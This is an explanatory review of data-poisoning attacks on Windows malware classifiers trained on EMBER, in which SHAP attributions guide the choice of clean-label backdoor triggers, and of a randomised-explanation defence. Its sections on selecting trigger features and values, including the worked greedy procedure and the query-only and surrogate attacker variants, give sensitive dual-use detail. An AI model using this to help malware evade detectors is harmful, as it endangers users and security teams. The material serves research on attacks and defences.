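# Data poisoning guided by feature attributions, and defence by randomising explanations

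## Feature attributions, poisoned training data and services that explain their predictions

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature pushed a model towards its prediction. Attributions show an attacker which features the model relies on, and so which ones are worth tampering with. A provider can respond by slightly randomising the attributions before releasing them, but this makes them less accurate for users.

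The standard case is a malware classifier that a company runs on a cloud server to sort Windows programs into malware and goodware (harmless software). The company trains it on its own vetted files and a large stream of files submitted by the public. Anyone can send in a file and get back a label and an attribution. *XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses this setting for both an attack and a defence. The attacker is an ordinary user who queries the classifier to collect attributions and also submits files that end up in the next round of training.

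Security companies often depend on crowdsourced feeds for training data, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), because good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and harmless software is so varied that a company struggles to cover it alone. Some cloud services also explain their predictions. Nguyen and colleagues cite tools from Microsoft and IBM, and *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes an experiment that reconstructed users' private inputs from explanations by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Nguyen and colleagues model a public malware scanner that combines crowdsourced training data with explanations, but they don't tie it to a named product.

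### From one prediction to a ranking of features

Most of this research uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. A SHAP explanation is a small linear model that stands in for the complicated one at a single input:

g(x) = φ0 + Σ φj xj, summed over the features j = 1, …, M

Each xj is 1 if the value of feature j is known and 0 if it is missing. The constant φ0 is the average prediction when no feature is known, and φj is the attribution of feature j. When every feature is known, φ0 and the attributions must add up to the model's output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

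An attribution measures how far the expected prediction moves when a feature's value becomes known. That movement usually depends on which other features are known already, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could come to light. If F is the set of all M features and f(S) the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, then

φj = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ], summed over all subsets S of F that leave out j

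This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee show that it is the only additive attribution that is locally accurate, gives missing features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more in every context.

The malware studies measure the output in log-odds, where positive numbers indicate malware and negative ones goodware. In an invented example, the average file scores φ0 = 0.2, and file A has three features: sections of high entropy (their bytes look random, as in compressed or encrypted code), a digital signature and a debug section. The high entropy adds 2.0 to the score if the signature is unknown, but only 1.0 if it is known. Entropy comes before the signature in half of all orders, so its attribution is the average, +1.5. The signature lowers the score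 by 1.5 if the entropy is unknown and by 2.5 if it is known, so its attribution is −2.0. The debug section interacts with nothing and gets −0.3. File A therefore scores 0.2 + 1.5 − 2.0 − 0.3 = −0.6, a malware probability of about 35%, and with a threshold of 50% the service returns "goodware".

A single attribution explains a single file. To learn what the model relies on in general, an attacker adds up the attributions of many files, feature by feature, and gets what Nguyen and colleagues call an aggregated explanation. Here are three invented files:

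| | Section entropy | Digital signature | Debug section |
|---|---|---|---|
| File A | +1.5 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| File B | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| File C | +0.9 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | +2.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The signed sum ranks the signature as the most goodware-oriented feature and the debug section second. These are the top-k features for k = 2, and an attacker who wants malware to pass as goodware can use them. Ignoring the signs moves entropy into second place. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives the absolute sum as a natural measure of a feature's overall importance. Severi and colleagues use both sums, and they take a signed sum near zero to mean that the feature isn't aligned with either class, though strong pushes in opposite directions can also cancel to zero.

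An attacker doesn't necessarily need the provider's explanations. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people approximate them. One of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, Kernel SHAP, requires only the model's predictions on chosen inputs. An attacker can also train a surrogate model of the target and compute attributions on that. Oksuz and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that the target releases from those that the attacker derives, and they stress that the attacker can still derive explanations when the released ones are switched off or sanitised. This limits any defence that works by altering the provider's output.

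In this threat, the explanation is truthful and the attacker uses it against the model. The term "attack on explainable AI" also covers a separate line of research, in which the attacker manipulates the explanation to mislead its reader. Baniecki and Biecek survey the methods, such as a change to an image that is too small to see and leaves the predicted class alone but transforms the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, sort such forgeries by whether the adversary manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. This research also includes fairwashing, in which a company hides a biased model behind innocent-looking explanations. The vocabulary overlaps because poisoned training data can also be used to distort explanations. Randomisation is unusual because the provider knowingly gives honest users a slightly wrong explanation so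 that dishonest ones learn less. Any such defence therefore has to account for fidelity, the accuracy with which an explanation reports what the model relies on.

### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trained on them began to block real messages. Damage on that scale usually shows up in a provider's routine accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on only one sample, or a few, that the attacker has picked in advance.

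In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, in part of the training data, and the model learns to associate it with a class of the attacker's choice. The model then tends to assign that class to any input that carries the trigger. BadNets, the image-recognition attack that opened this line of work in 2017, put a small patch on some training pictures and changed their labels. In malware detection the chosen class is always goodware. If F is the cleanly trained classifier and Fb the backdoored one, the attacker wants Fb(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x and Fb(x) = goodware for malware with the trigger. As Severi and colleagues note, the attacker does the work at the start and can then reuse the trigger to get many different pieces of malware past the classifier.

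The BadNets method fails on a malware feed because the attacker doesn't control the labels. Platforms that take public submissions run each file through a pool of antivirus engines and label it according to their verdicts. If someone submits malware containing the trigger, the engines will probably flag it, and the classifier will learn to connect the trigger with malware, the opposite of what the attacker wants. So the attacker submits harmless files containing the trigger instead. The engines correctly label them goodware, and the classifier learns to connect the trigger with goodware. This is clean-label poisoning, and NIST uses malware feeds to illustrate it. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, and *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes them as stealthier but less often successful than attacks that change labels.

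The labelling rules for EMBER2024, a public collection of features from 3.2 million files, give an idea of how much outside labelling constrains an attacker. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) took their verdicts from VirusTotal, a site that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious only if at least five products without known ties to one another did. They discarded the files in between. To get malware labelled benign, an attacker would have to still evade every product a month after submitting it. Evading them all at first is less rare, and the collection includes 6,315 malicious files that no product initially detected. A provider that assigned labels at the first scan would have labelled all of these benign, so the clean-label assumption holds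 much better for feeds that wait and scan again.

### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set, so 6,000 poisoned files out of 600,000 is a rate of 1%. In a clean-label attack, all the poisoned files are goodware (harmless files). If goodware is half the training set, a 1% poisoning rate means that 2% of the goodware carries the trigger.

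The attack success rate is the share of malware files carrying the trigger that the poisoned model classifies as goodware, counting only files that the clean model classifies correctly. A good backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary test files, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recommends an explicit backdoor measure. Severi and colleagues report the poisoned model's accuracy on malware with the trigger, which starts at 100% and falls as the attack gets stronger. An accuracy of 3% in their results is therefore a success rate of 97%.

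The definitions differ in whether the clean model must detect the malware before or after the trigger is added. Severi and colleagues, like Nguyen and colleagues, start from malware that the clean model detected without the trigger. A trigger made of typical goodware values might occasionally fool even a clean model, and this definition would count those cases as successes of the poisoning. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, word theirs more strictly, counting malware with the trigger that the clean model detects and the backdoored model classifies as benign. Comparing the clean model's classifications with and without the trigger would separate the trigger's own effect from that of the poisoning.

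### The EMBER data and its two models

The attack by Severi and colleagues and the defence by Nguyen and colleagues both use *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a shared benchmark covering 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 600,000 labelled files, half malware and half harmless, and 300,000 unlabelled ones. The test set has 200,000 files, also evenly split. The release contains features and file fingerprints but not the programs themselves, partly because copyright restricts the sharing of harmless software.

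Each file becomes a row of 2,351 numbers. Some describe its structure, such as its size, header fields, imported functions and section properties. Others summarise its raw bytes and readable text. Many of the columns are hashed, meaning that a formula assigns thousands of possible function names to a fixed number of slots, so one column can stand for several unrelated names. An attribution for such a column is hard for a person to interpret. It is also hard for an attacker to use on a real file, because the attacker would have to work backwards through the hash to set the column to a chosen value.

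Anderson and Roth called a file malicious if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it and benign if none did. They concede that this makes EMBER a fairly easy dataset, because it leaves out the disputed files. Their baseline model uses LightGBM, a boosted-tree method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. With default settings (100 trees of 31 leaves each), it caught about 93% of the malware in the test set and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless files.

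Severi and colleagues added a neural network, EmberNN, with four densely connected layers. Before poisoning, it did slightly better than LightGBM. It missed 1.1% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.7% of goodware, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% for LightGBM. Tree ensembles and neural networks separate the classes in very different ways, so testing both gives some idea of whether an attack depends on the type of model.

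EMBER's files date from 2017 and earlier, and malware has changed a good deal since. EMBER2024 covers files from September 2023 to December 2024 and increases the number of features per file to 2,568. Utomo and colleagues tested the same kind of backdoor on EMBER2024's 64-bit Windows files and on EMBER's 2018 edition.

### Randomised response and the privacy budget

The defence is based on a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for questions people are reluctant to answer honestly. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is "yes", because the coin may have produced it.

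The survey results can still be used to estimate the share of the group whose true answer is yes. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. If p is the share whose true answer is yes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. A result of 35% "yes" therefore gives an estimate of 20% for p.

Local differential privacy measures how much protection the coin gives. A randomised procedure A satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output O,

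Pr[A(x) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) = O]

Local differential privacy requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another. In the coin survey, the inputs are the two possible true answers. A given response has probability 3/4 under one and 1/4 under the other, so the ratio is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. This ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more randomisation. "Local" means that each answer is randomised before it reaches whoever collects the data.

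The scale of ε is exponential, which makes budgets easy to misjudge. For one yes-or-no question, the best procedure at ε = 0.1 returns the true answer 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At ε = 1 it does so 73% of the time. At ε = 10 it returns a false answer only about once in 22,000 times, which gives almost no protection. Budgets also add up over independent answers, so ten questions at ε = 1 each have a total budget of 10, although each answer is still quite noisy. A total budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many random choices share it. In Nguyen and colleagues' defence, those choices concern which features appear among the top k of an explanation.

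## How attribution scores are turned into a backdoor trigger

An attacker who builds a backdoor trigger from a table of features must choose which columns to change and what value to put in each. Severi and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) use SHAP values to make both choices. They describe their method as the first general, model-agnostic way of using explanation tools to build backdoors for feature-based classifiers. "Model-agnostic" means that the attacker needs attributions for the model's predictions but nothing specific to the type of model. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, credit them with the first study of clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

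Utomo and colleagues write a trigger of k features as T = {(f1, v1), …, (fk, vk)}. The attacker inserts it into a file's row by setting each feature fi to its value vi and changing nothing else.

### Weak evidence and goodware evidence

The poisoned samples share the same values for k features, so they form a dense cluster in those dimensions, and training moves the model's decision boundary to fit it. Other training samples near the cluster can keep the boundary from moving, as can the features outside the trigger, which still make malware recognisable. Severi and colleagues argue that a small trigger can nevertheless move the boundary if the poisoned samples are dense enough, if few other samples lie nearby, or if the model has little confidence in that region. The attacker controls the density through the number of poisoned samples, and the region through the choice of features and values.

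SHAP values help the attacker choose a region. Severi and colleagues treat them as a rough measure of the model's confidence along each feature. A sum of SHAP values near zero indicates a region where the model has little evidence for either class, and a strongly negative sum indicates one the model already associates with goodware.

This suggests two strategies for choosing the trigger's values. The attacker can choose values that hardly any ordinary files have. The poisoned samples then supply nearly all the evidence about those values, so the model can learn to associate them with goodware without losing accuracy elsewhere. Alternatively, the attacker can choose values that many harmless files already have, which hides the trigger among ordinary goodware. The poisoned samples then strengthen the existing association between those values and goodware until it outweighs the signs of malware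 in the other columns.

SHAP values are an imperfect measure of confidence. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature j is wj(xj − E[xj]), the model's weight for the feature times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A file with an average value for the feature therefore gets an attribution of zero, however large the weight. If the attacker sums a feature's SHAP values over the same files that define the average, the differences cancel and the sum is exactly zero. So for a linear model, signed sums are informative only if the attacker's files differ from the reference files. In a non-linear model, interactions between features can also produce a non-zero sum.

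Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that an attribution has meaning only relative to its reference and a rule for handling unknown features. One common rule fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and another takes the known ones into account. The two rules are guaranteed to give the same SHAP values only if the features are independent, and many of EMBER's aren't. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

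The attacker can tolerate much of this imprecision because they only need to find a few influential features among 2,351. Severi and colleagues created working triggers using a SHAP method designed for trees on LightGBM and a gradient-based one on their neural network.

### Choosing the features

Let Sij be the SHAP value of feature j in sample i. Severi and colleagues define two feature selectors, which correspond to the signed and absolute sums introduced earlier:

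- LargeSHAP computes Σi Sij for each column and, for this attack, takes the most negative.
- LargeAbsSHAP computes Σi |Sij| for each column and takes the largest.

LargeSHAP suits an attacker who wants to hide among goodware. LargeAbsSHAP measures how much the model uses a feature, whichever class the feature favours. Severi and colleagues compare LargeAbsSHAP to the usual importance score for decision trees, which depends on how often the trees split on a feature and how well those splits separate the classes.

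The strategy of overwhelming weak evidence uses LargeAbsSHAP to select features that have a large effect on predictions. The evidence is weak because of the values the attacker chooses for those features, which are rare in the training data or only weakly associated with a class.

Evidence from other kinds of tabular data is mixed on whether importance matters this much. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, describes an earlier attack that chose the six least important features and set them to values higher than any in the dataset. It also reports that a later study, Tabdoor, found a weaker relation between importance and attack success. An attacker who can enter out-of-range values may not need an important feature, because no clean record contains those values. Severi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only values that occur in real harmless files.

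### Choosing the values

Their three value selectors range from the rarest values to common ones. MinPopulation takes the value that occurs least often in the column. The other two calculate a score for each value v and take the lowest:

CountSHAP: α · (1/cv) + β · Σ S, summed over the samples with value v

CountAbsSHAP: α · (1/cv) + β · Σ |S|, summed over the samples with value v

Here cv is the number of samples with the value, and S is the feature's SHAP value in each of them. The weights α and β set the balance between frequency and attribution, and Severi and colleagues set both to 1. An invented column with three values shows how the selectors differ:

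| Value | Files with it | SHAP value in each file | CountSHAP score | CountAbsSHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | +0.4 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| q | 50 | +0.002 in half, −0.002 in half | 0.02 + 0 = 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 |
| r | 1,000 | −0.5 | 0.001 − 500 = −499.999 | 0.001 + 500 = 500.001 |

MinPopulation picks p, which occurs once. CountSHAP picks r, a common value that points strongly to goodware. CountAbsSHAP picks q, which is neither very rare nor informative about the class.

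In CountSHAP, the term 1/cv is at most 1, while the sum of attributions can reach the hundreds. Frequency therefore matters mainly because a common value has more negative attributions to add up.

In CountAbsSHAP, a higher count c of files containing a value lowers the first term, 1/c, but adds more absolute attributions to the sum in the second. If the average absolute attribution is s, the score is 1/c + c·s, which is lowest when c = 1/√s. That is 10 files for s = 0.01 and 100 files for s = 0.0001. In a training set of 600,000 files, the formula therefore favours values that are still quite rare, unless their attributions are almost exactly zero, although Severi and colleagues present it as a compromise between rare and popular values. That rarity may be why, in tests by Utomo and colleagues, a standard outlier filter caught nearly all the samples poisoned with either CountAbsSHAP or MinPopulation.

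Utomo and colleagues also measured how much the choice of values matters by itself, keeping the same 17 trigger features and poisoning 1% of a sample of EMBER's 2018 edition each time. Averaged over three runs with randomly chosen goodware, the attack success rate was 78% with MinPopulation and 6% with values copied from typical goodware. Several of their new selectors use values between these two, such as the 95th percentile of goodware, which reached 46%.

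### Independent selection

Severi and colleagues choose features and values separately to build a trigger that overwhelms weak evidence. They take the features ranked highest by LargeAbsSHAP, then choose a value for each one independently with MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP. This gives the strongest choice for each feature but ignores whether the values ever occur together. Northeastern University's lecture slides on the attack, *Poisoning static malware classification*, describe these triggers as easier for a model to memorise and the poisoned samples as easier to identify.

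### Greedy combined selection

To hide among goodware, the values have to fit together. Severi and colleagues achieve this by making each choice narrow the data for the next one. They start with the attacker's full table of samples and the matching table of SHAP values, and repeat four steps:

1. Add up the SHAP values in each unused column over the remaining rows, and take the most negative column (LargeSHAP).
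2. Score the values in that column over the remaining rows, and take the lowest score (CountSHAP).
3. Add the feature and its value to the trigger.
4. Delete every row that doesn't have this value.

The loop ends when the trigger has the desired number of features. The following table uses invented data for four goodware samples (G1 to G4), two malware samples (M1 and M2) and three abstract features. Each cell shows the feature's value, with its SHAP value in brackets.

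| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 (−0.9) | 4 (−0.2) | 7 (−0.6) |
| G2 | 1 (−0.8) | 4 (−0.1) | 7 (−0.5) |
| G3 | 1 (−0.7) | 9 (+0.1) | 2 (−0.1) |
| G4 | 2 (−0.3) | 4 (−2.2) | 2 (−0.2) |
| M1 | 3 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.9) | 5 (+0.4) |
| M2 | 3 (+0.4) | 6 (+0.6) | 5 (+0.5) |
| Signed sum | −1.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Absolute sum | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Suppose the attacker wants a trigger of two features. Feature A has the most negative signed sum, so the attacker picks it first. Its value 1 occurs in three samples whose SHAP values add up to −2.4, which gives a CountSHAP score of 1/3 − 2.4 = −2.07. The value 2 scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the value 3 scores 1/2 + 0.9 = 1.4. The attacker chooses A = 1, which has the lowest score, and deletes the samples without it, G4, M1 and M2.

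B was the next most goodware-oriented feature in the full table, but almost all of that came from G4, which has been removed. In the three remaining rows, B sums to −0.2 and C to −1.2, so the attacker chooses C. The value 7 scores 1/2 − 1.1 = −0.6 and the value 2 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the attacker chooses 7, which has the lower score. The trigger is therefore A = 1 and C = 7, which G1 and G2 both have. If the attacker wanted a third feature, only B would be left. G1 and G2 both have B = 4, so all three values would still occur together in two real samples.

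Independent selection on the same table gives a different trigger. The absolute sums put B first and A second. MinPopulation then picks B = 9, which only G3 has, and A = 2, which only G4 has, so no sample in the table has both values. CountAbsSHAP happens to pick the same two values.

Severi and colleagues compute the SHAP values in the table once and then only delete rows, which saves a lot of computation but makes the procedure approximate. C's attribution in G1 is an average over many situations, including those in which the value of A is still unknown, so it doesn't measure exactly how much C = 7 adds once A = 1 is in place. The procedure also never reverses a choice, so a first feature that looks good alone can rule out a better combination later.

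The attacker may also have to avoid some values, for example because changing a feature in one direction would break the program. Severi and colleagues artificially raise the SHAP values of unsuitable entries in the table, so the search is less likely to choose them. They also require that the available features don't depend on features outside that set. Otherwise the trigger's values could be consistent with one another but contradict the rest of the row.

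### Why the greedy trigger resembles real goodware

In the invented table, inserting the greedy trigger into G4 changes its row from (2, 4, 2) to (1, 4, 7), which is identical to G1 and G2. The independent trigger would change it to (2, 9, 2), which matches no sample. The greedy trigger doesn't always produce a natural row. Inserted into G3, it gives (1, 9, 7), which no sample has. But the trigger's values always occur together in at least one row, because the attacker chooses each value from rows that contain all the earlier ones.

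On the EMBER data, Severi and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of ordinary samples still matched a greedy trigger of up to 32 features. When features were selected independently, no ordinary sample still matched after three or four. Roughly, if each independently chosen value occurs in 1% of files and the columns are unrelated, then out of 600,000 files, 6,000 match the first feature, 60 match the first two and fewer than one matches all three. For about 475 files to remain after 32 greedy steps, each step must keep 80% of the files on average. This is possible only because many columns are closely related, so files with the same value in one column often agree in others.

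Severi and colleagues also tested how well cleanly trained models recognised goodware after a trigger was inserted. The greedy trigger changed the neural network's accuracy on these files by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. With the independent triggers, the network often recognised almost none of them as goodware, which suggests that the inserted values had taken the files well outside the normal range.

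The greedy trigger often makes even a clean model misclassify malware, because the trigger's values are typical of goodware. This inflates the attack success rate. Tian and colleagues tested triggers on malware that a cleanly trained EMBER neural network had correctly detected. Greedy triggers of 4, 8 and 16 features made the network misclassify 56%, 74% and 81% of these files, while neither kind of independent trigger caused any misclassifications.

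The contrast was weaker on Tian and colleagues' Android data, where each feature is either present or absent. With 16 features, a clean model misclassified 76% of malware carrying the CountAbsSHAP trigger and 36% carrying the MinPopulation trigger. These features have no unusual values to choose from, so even an independent trigger is likely to contain some evidence of goodware.

A model poisoned with samples that blend in with the training data can still be detected. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. It scored 0.919 against the greedy attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later work still uses values that belong together. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) generate less conspicuous triggers for network traffic classifiers using Bayesian networks, which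 model how features depend on one another.

### Rare values without explanations

Tian and colleagues dispute that a region full of goodware is a good place for a trigger. They argue that the model has to keep classifying the many ordinary files there correctly, which limits how far the poisoned samples can change the model. They consider low density far more important than whether a feature points to goodware.

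Their own method does not use attributions to choose the trigger. For each feature they compute the variation ratio, 1 − fm/N, where N is the number of recorded values and fm is how many of them equal the most common one. A low ratio means most files have the same value and the rest of the range is nearly empty. They divide continuous features into five segments, select features with low ratios, and then take the rarest value in the least populated segment as the trigger value.

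The variation-ratio method fixes a weakness in MinPopulation, which selects a rare value without checking whether nearby values are also rare. For one EMBER feature, the number of sections of size zero, MinPopulation selected 6 and the variation-ratio method selected 17. For another, a count of registry references, they selected 77 and 874 respectively. Few files may have exactly 77 references, but others have 76 or 78, and a classifier that splits the range at a threshold will usually treat all three values alike. Few files have values near 874, so there is little to interfere with the trigger.

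With four features and 30 poisoned files chosen for their similarity to malware, the variation-ratio trigger made the EMBER neural network misclassify 99% of malware, compared with 15% for LargeAbsSHAP with MinPopulation. The variation-ratio trigger had no such advantage when Tian and colleagues built it with a neural network and tested it on LightGBM. Attributions are therefore useful but not always necessary for building a trigger, since an attacker with a representative collection of files can look for empty regions directly.

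Nguyen and colleagues model a service that returns explanations, so each response gives the attacker one row of a SHAP table. Their simplified attack needs only the aggregated explanation. The full greedy procedure also needs the individual rows, because each step sums the rows for only the remaining files. A provider that alters the explanations can distort the attacker's ranking of features and any value score that includes SHAP values. MinPopulation uses only the feature values, so altered explanations don't affect it once the attacker has chosen the features.

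## What the attack achieves, and how much the attacker must know

Altering released explanations can hinder only attackers who rely on them. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, the first version of their USENIX paper, tested six kinds of attacker. The strongest has the model and all its training data. The weakest can alter only 17 features and must estimate SHAP values by querying the model. All six know which features the classifier uses, and none controls the labels.

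The figures below are all attack success rates.

### With full knowledge of the model

The strongest attacker computes SHAP values from the model itself and can set any feature to any value found in harmless training files. Severi and colleagues put the trigger into between 1,500 and 12,000 randomly chosen harmless files (0.25% to 2% of the training set's size). They trained the model on the poisoned data, then put the same trigger into test malware that the clean model had detected. They ran each attack five times and averaged the results.

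Against LightGBM, the best eight-feature trigger succeeded on 97% of the malware with 6,000 poisoned samples (1%). This independent trigger took its features from LargeAbsSHAP and its values from CountAbsSHAP. With 1,500 samples, it succeeded on 69%. Using 16 features with 1,500 samples raised the success rate to 98%, so doubling the trigger size helped about as much as quadrupling the number of samples. With four features, the success rate at 1% poisoning was 60%.

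The other two kinds of trigger were weaker at eight features and 1% poisoning. The independent trigger with MinPopulation values reached 85% and the greedy one 76%. At 16 features, all three exceeded 99%. Accuracy on ordinary test files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

The neural network, EmberNN, was harder to attack. At 1% poisoning, a greedy trigger needed 32 features to reach 95% and 128 features to reach 99%. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed close to its original 99.1%.

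More poisoned samples didn't help against EmberNN. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the success rate of a 16-feature greedy trigger stayed between 88% and 90%, while that of the independent trigger with CountAbsSHAP values fell from 79% to 63% to 46%. Tian and colleagues found that the quality of poisoned samples matters more than the quantity, and that many poorly chosen samples can weaken an attack, which may explain the fall. They reached 95% on their own EMBER network with the same kind of 16-feature trigger and only 300 poisoned samples, chosen for their similarity to malware.

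The flat result for the greedy trigger probably has a different cause, since a trigger of this kind and size fooled even Tian and colleagues' clean network on 81% of malware. Their network is similar in design to EmberNN, though not identical, so poisoning may account for only a small part of the 88–90%. Poisoning clearly matters more on LightGBM, where the success rate of the eight-feature greedy trigger rose from 50% to 82% as the poisoning rate increased from 0.25% to 2%.

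The final version of the paper, which Severi and colleagues published in August 2021, extends the attack to PDF documents and Android apps. Tian and colleagues' Android experiments show how much of the success can come from the trigger alone. Their network uses 1,507 features, and they added 1,000 poisoned samples to a training set of 220,000 apps. With a greedy trigger of four features, the clean network misclassified 25% of the malware and the poisoned network 59%. With 32 features, the clean network misclassified 99% and the poisoned one 97%, so an attacker who can alter that many features has no reason to poison the training data.

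### With less knowledge

Severi and colleagues first limited the attacker to 20% of the training set. The attacker trained a LightGBM surrogate on this data, computed SHAP values on the surrogate, and used the resulting 16-feature trigger against a model trained on the full set. The success rate was at least 96%, essentially the same as with all the data. (This figure treats the paper's remaining accuracy of about 0.04 as a fraction. If it is a percentage, the success rate was higher.) The 20% came from the victim's own training set, which an outsider might not have access to.

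In the next experiment, the attacker had no access to the target model, and instead computed SHAP values on EmberNN to attack LightGBM, and vice versa. A greedy 16-feature trigger built on EmberNN succeeded on about 82% of malware against LightGBM at 1% poisoning, compared with over 99% for one built on LightGBM itself. Both models were trained on EMBER, so this experiment shows that a trigger can carry over between types of model, but is weak evidence about an attacker whose data come from somewhere else.

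Limiting which features the attacker could alter weakened the attack far more. Severi and colleagues excluded EMBER's 2,316 hashed features and any feature that changes whenever another one does, such as the total number of sections. They also excluded values that would stop a program from working. This left 17 features. At 1% poisoning, the best trigger made from them succeeded on 44% of malware against LightGBM and 59% against EmberNN. At 2% poisoning, the attack on LightGBM succeeded about as often as the strongest attacker's had at 1%.

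The 17-feature LightGBM trigger was also tested in a sandbox on real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious. It could be inserted into 75 of the harmless files, all of which were still judged benign. Only 47 of the malicious files still behaved as malware with the trigger inserted. A success rate measured on feature tables therefore overstates how much existing malware an attacker could get past the classifier, although someone writing new malware could design it around the trigger.

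Finally, Severi and colleagues tested attackers who faced the feature limit and also could not inspect the model. With SHAP values from a surrogate model, the 17-feature attack succeeded on 45% of malware against LightGBM and 43% against EmberNN. Another attacker used Kernel SHAP, which needs only the target model's predictions, and succeeded on 55% against LightGBM.

| Attacker | Target | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Source of the SHAP values |
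|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | LightGBM | 8 features, independent | 0.25% | 69% | Target model |
| Full knowledge | LightGBM | 8 features, independent | 1% | 97% | Target model |
| Full knowledge | EmberNN | 32 features, greedy | 1% | 95% | Target model |
| Full knowledge | EmberNN | 128 features, greedy | 1% | 99% | Target model |
| 20% of the training data | LightGBM | 16 features, independent | 1% | At least 96% | Surrogate |
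| No access to the model | LightGBM | 16 features, greedy | 1% | About 82% | Surrogate |
| 17 alterable features | LightGBM | 17 features, independent | 1% | 44% | Target model |
| 17 alterable features | EmberNN | 17 features, independent | 1% | 59% | Target model |
| 17 alterable features, no access to the model | LightGBM | 17 features, greedy | Not stated | 45% | Surrogate |
| 17 alterable features, no access to the model | EmberNN | 17 features, independent | Not stated | 43% | Surrogate |
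| 17 alterable features, queries only | LightGBM | 17 features, independent | 1% | 55% | Target's predictions |
| Full knowledge (Tian and colleagues) | Android network | 4 features, greedy | 0.5% | 59% (25% before poisoning) | Target model |
| Full knowledge (Tian and colleagues) | Android network | 32 features, greedy | 0.5% | 97% (99% before poisoning) | Target model |

With 17 features, the query-only attacker did better against LightGBM than the attacker who computed SHAP values from the model itself, 55% to 44%. The figures come from separate experiments, so the gap may be chance, and Severi and colleagues call the two attackers comparable. The LightGBM results therefore provide no evidence that direct access to the model helps an attacker limited to 17 features.

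### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five paths by which an explanation can reach an attacker:

- Target-released: the service returns the explanation in response to the attacker's own query.
- Attacker-derived: the attacker works out the explanation from the target's predictions or from a surrogate model.
- Secondary disclosure: the attacker gets hold of an explanation that the service produced for someone else, for example because that person shared it or a database leaked.
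- Privileged access: the attacker uses information that normally only the model's owner has, such as data from training or debugging.
- Released global artefact: the owner publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a simplified version of it, which stays available however tightly the owner restricts later queries.

Their survey covers attacks that steal models or private data, and none of its 25 studies is about poisoning, but the paths apply equally to poisoning. Two of Severi and colleagues' six attackers have privileged access. Both have full knowledge, but one can alter only 17 features. The other four derive their explanations, three from a surrogate and one from the target's predictions. None of the six needs a released explanation, so switching off the provider's explanations would not affect them.

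Nguyen and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, takes the first path and collects explanations from the service. The other two paths could also supply what a poisoning attack needs. An attacker could add up attributions from other users' leaked reports, or skip that step by using a published ranking of the model's most important features.

A released explanation saves the attacker queries. Seventeen features have 131,072 subsets, and Kernel SHAP needs many predictions to explain a single file even though it samples only some of them. A service that returns SHAP values replaces those queries with one request and can cover all 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues' query-only attacker estimated values for only the 17 features that could be altered. Released explanations should therefore help most when the attacker wants to rank thousands of features or has a tight limit on queries.

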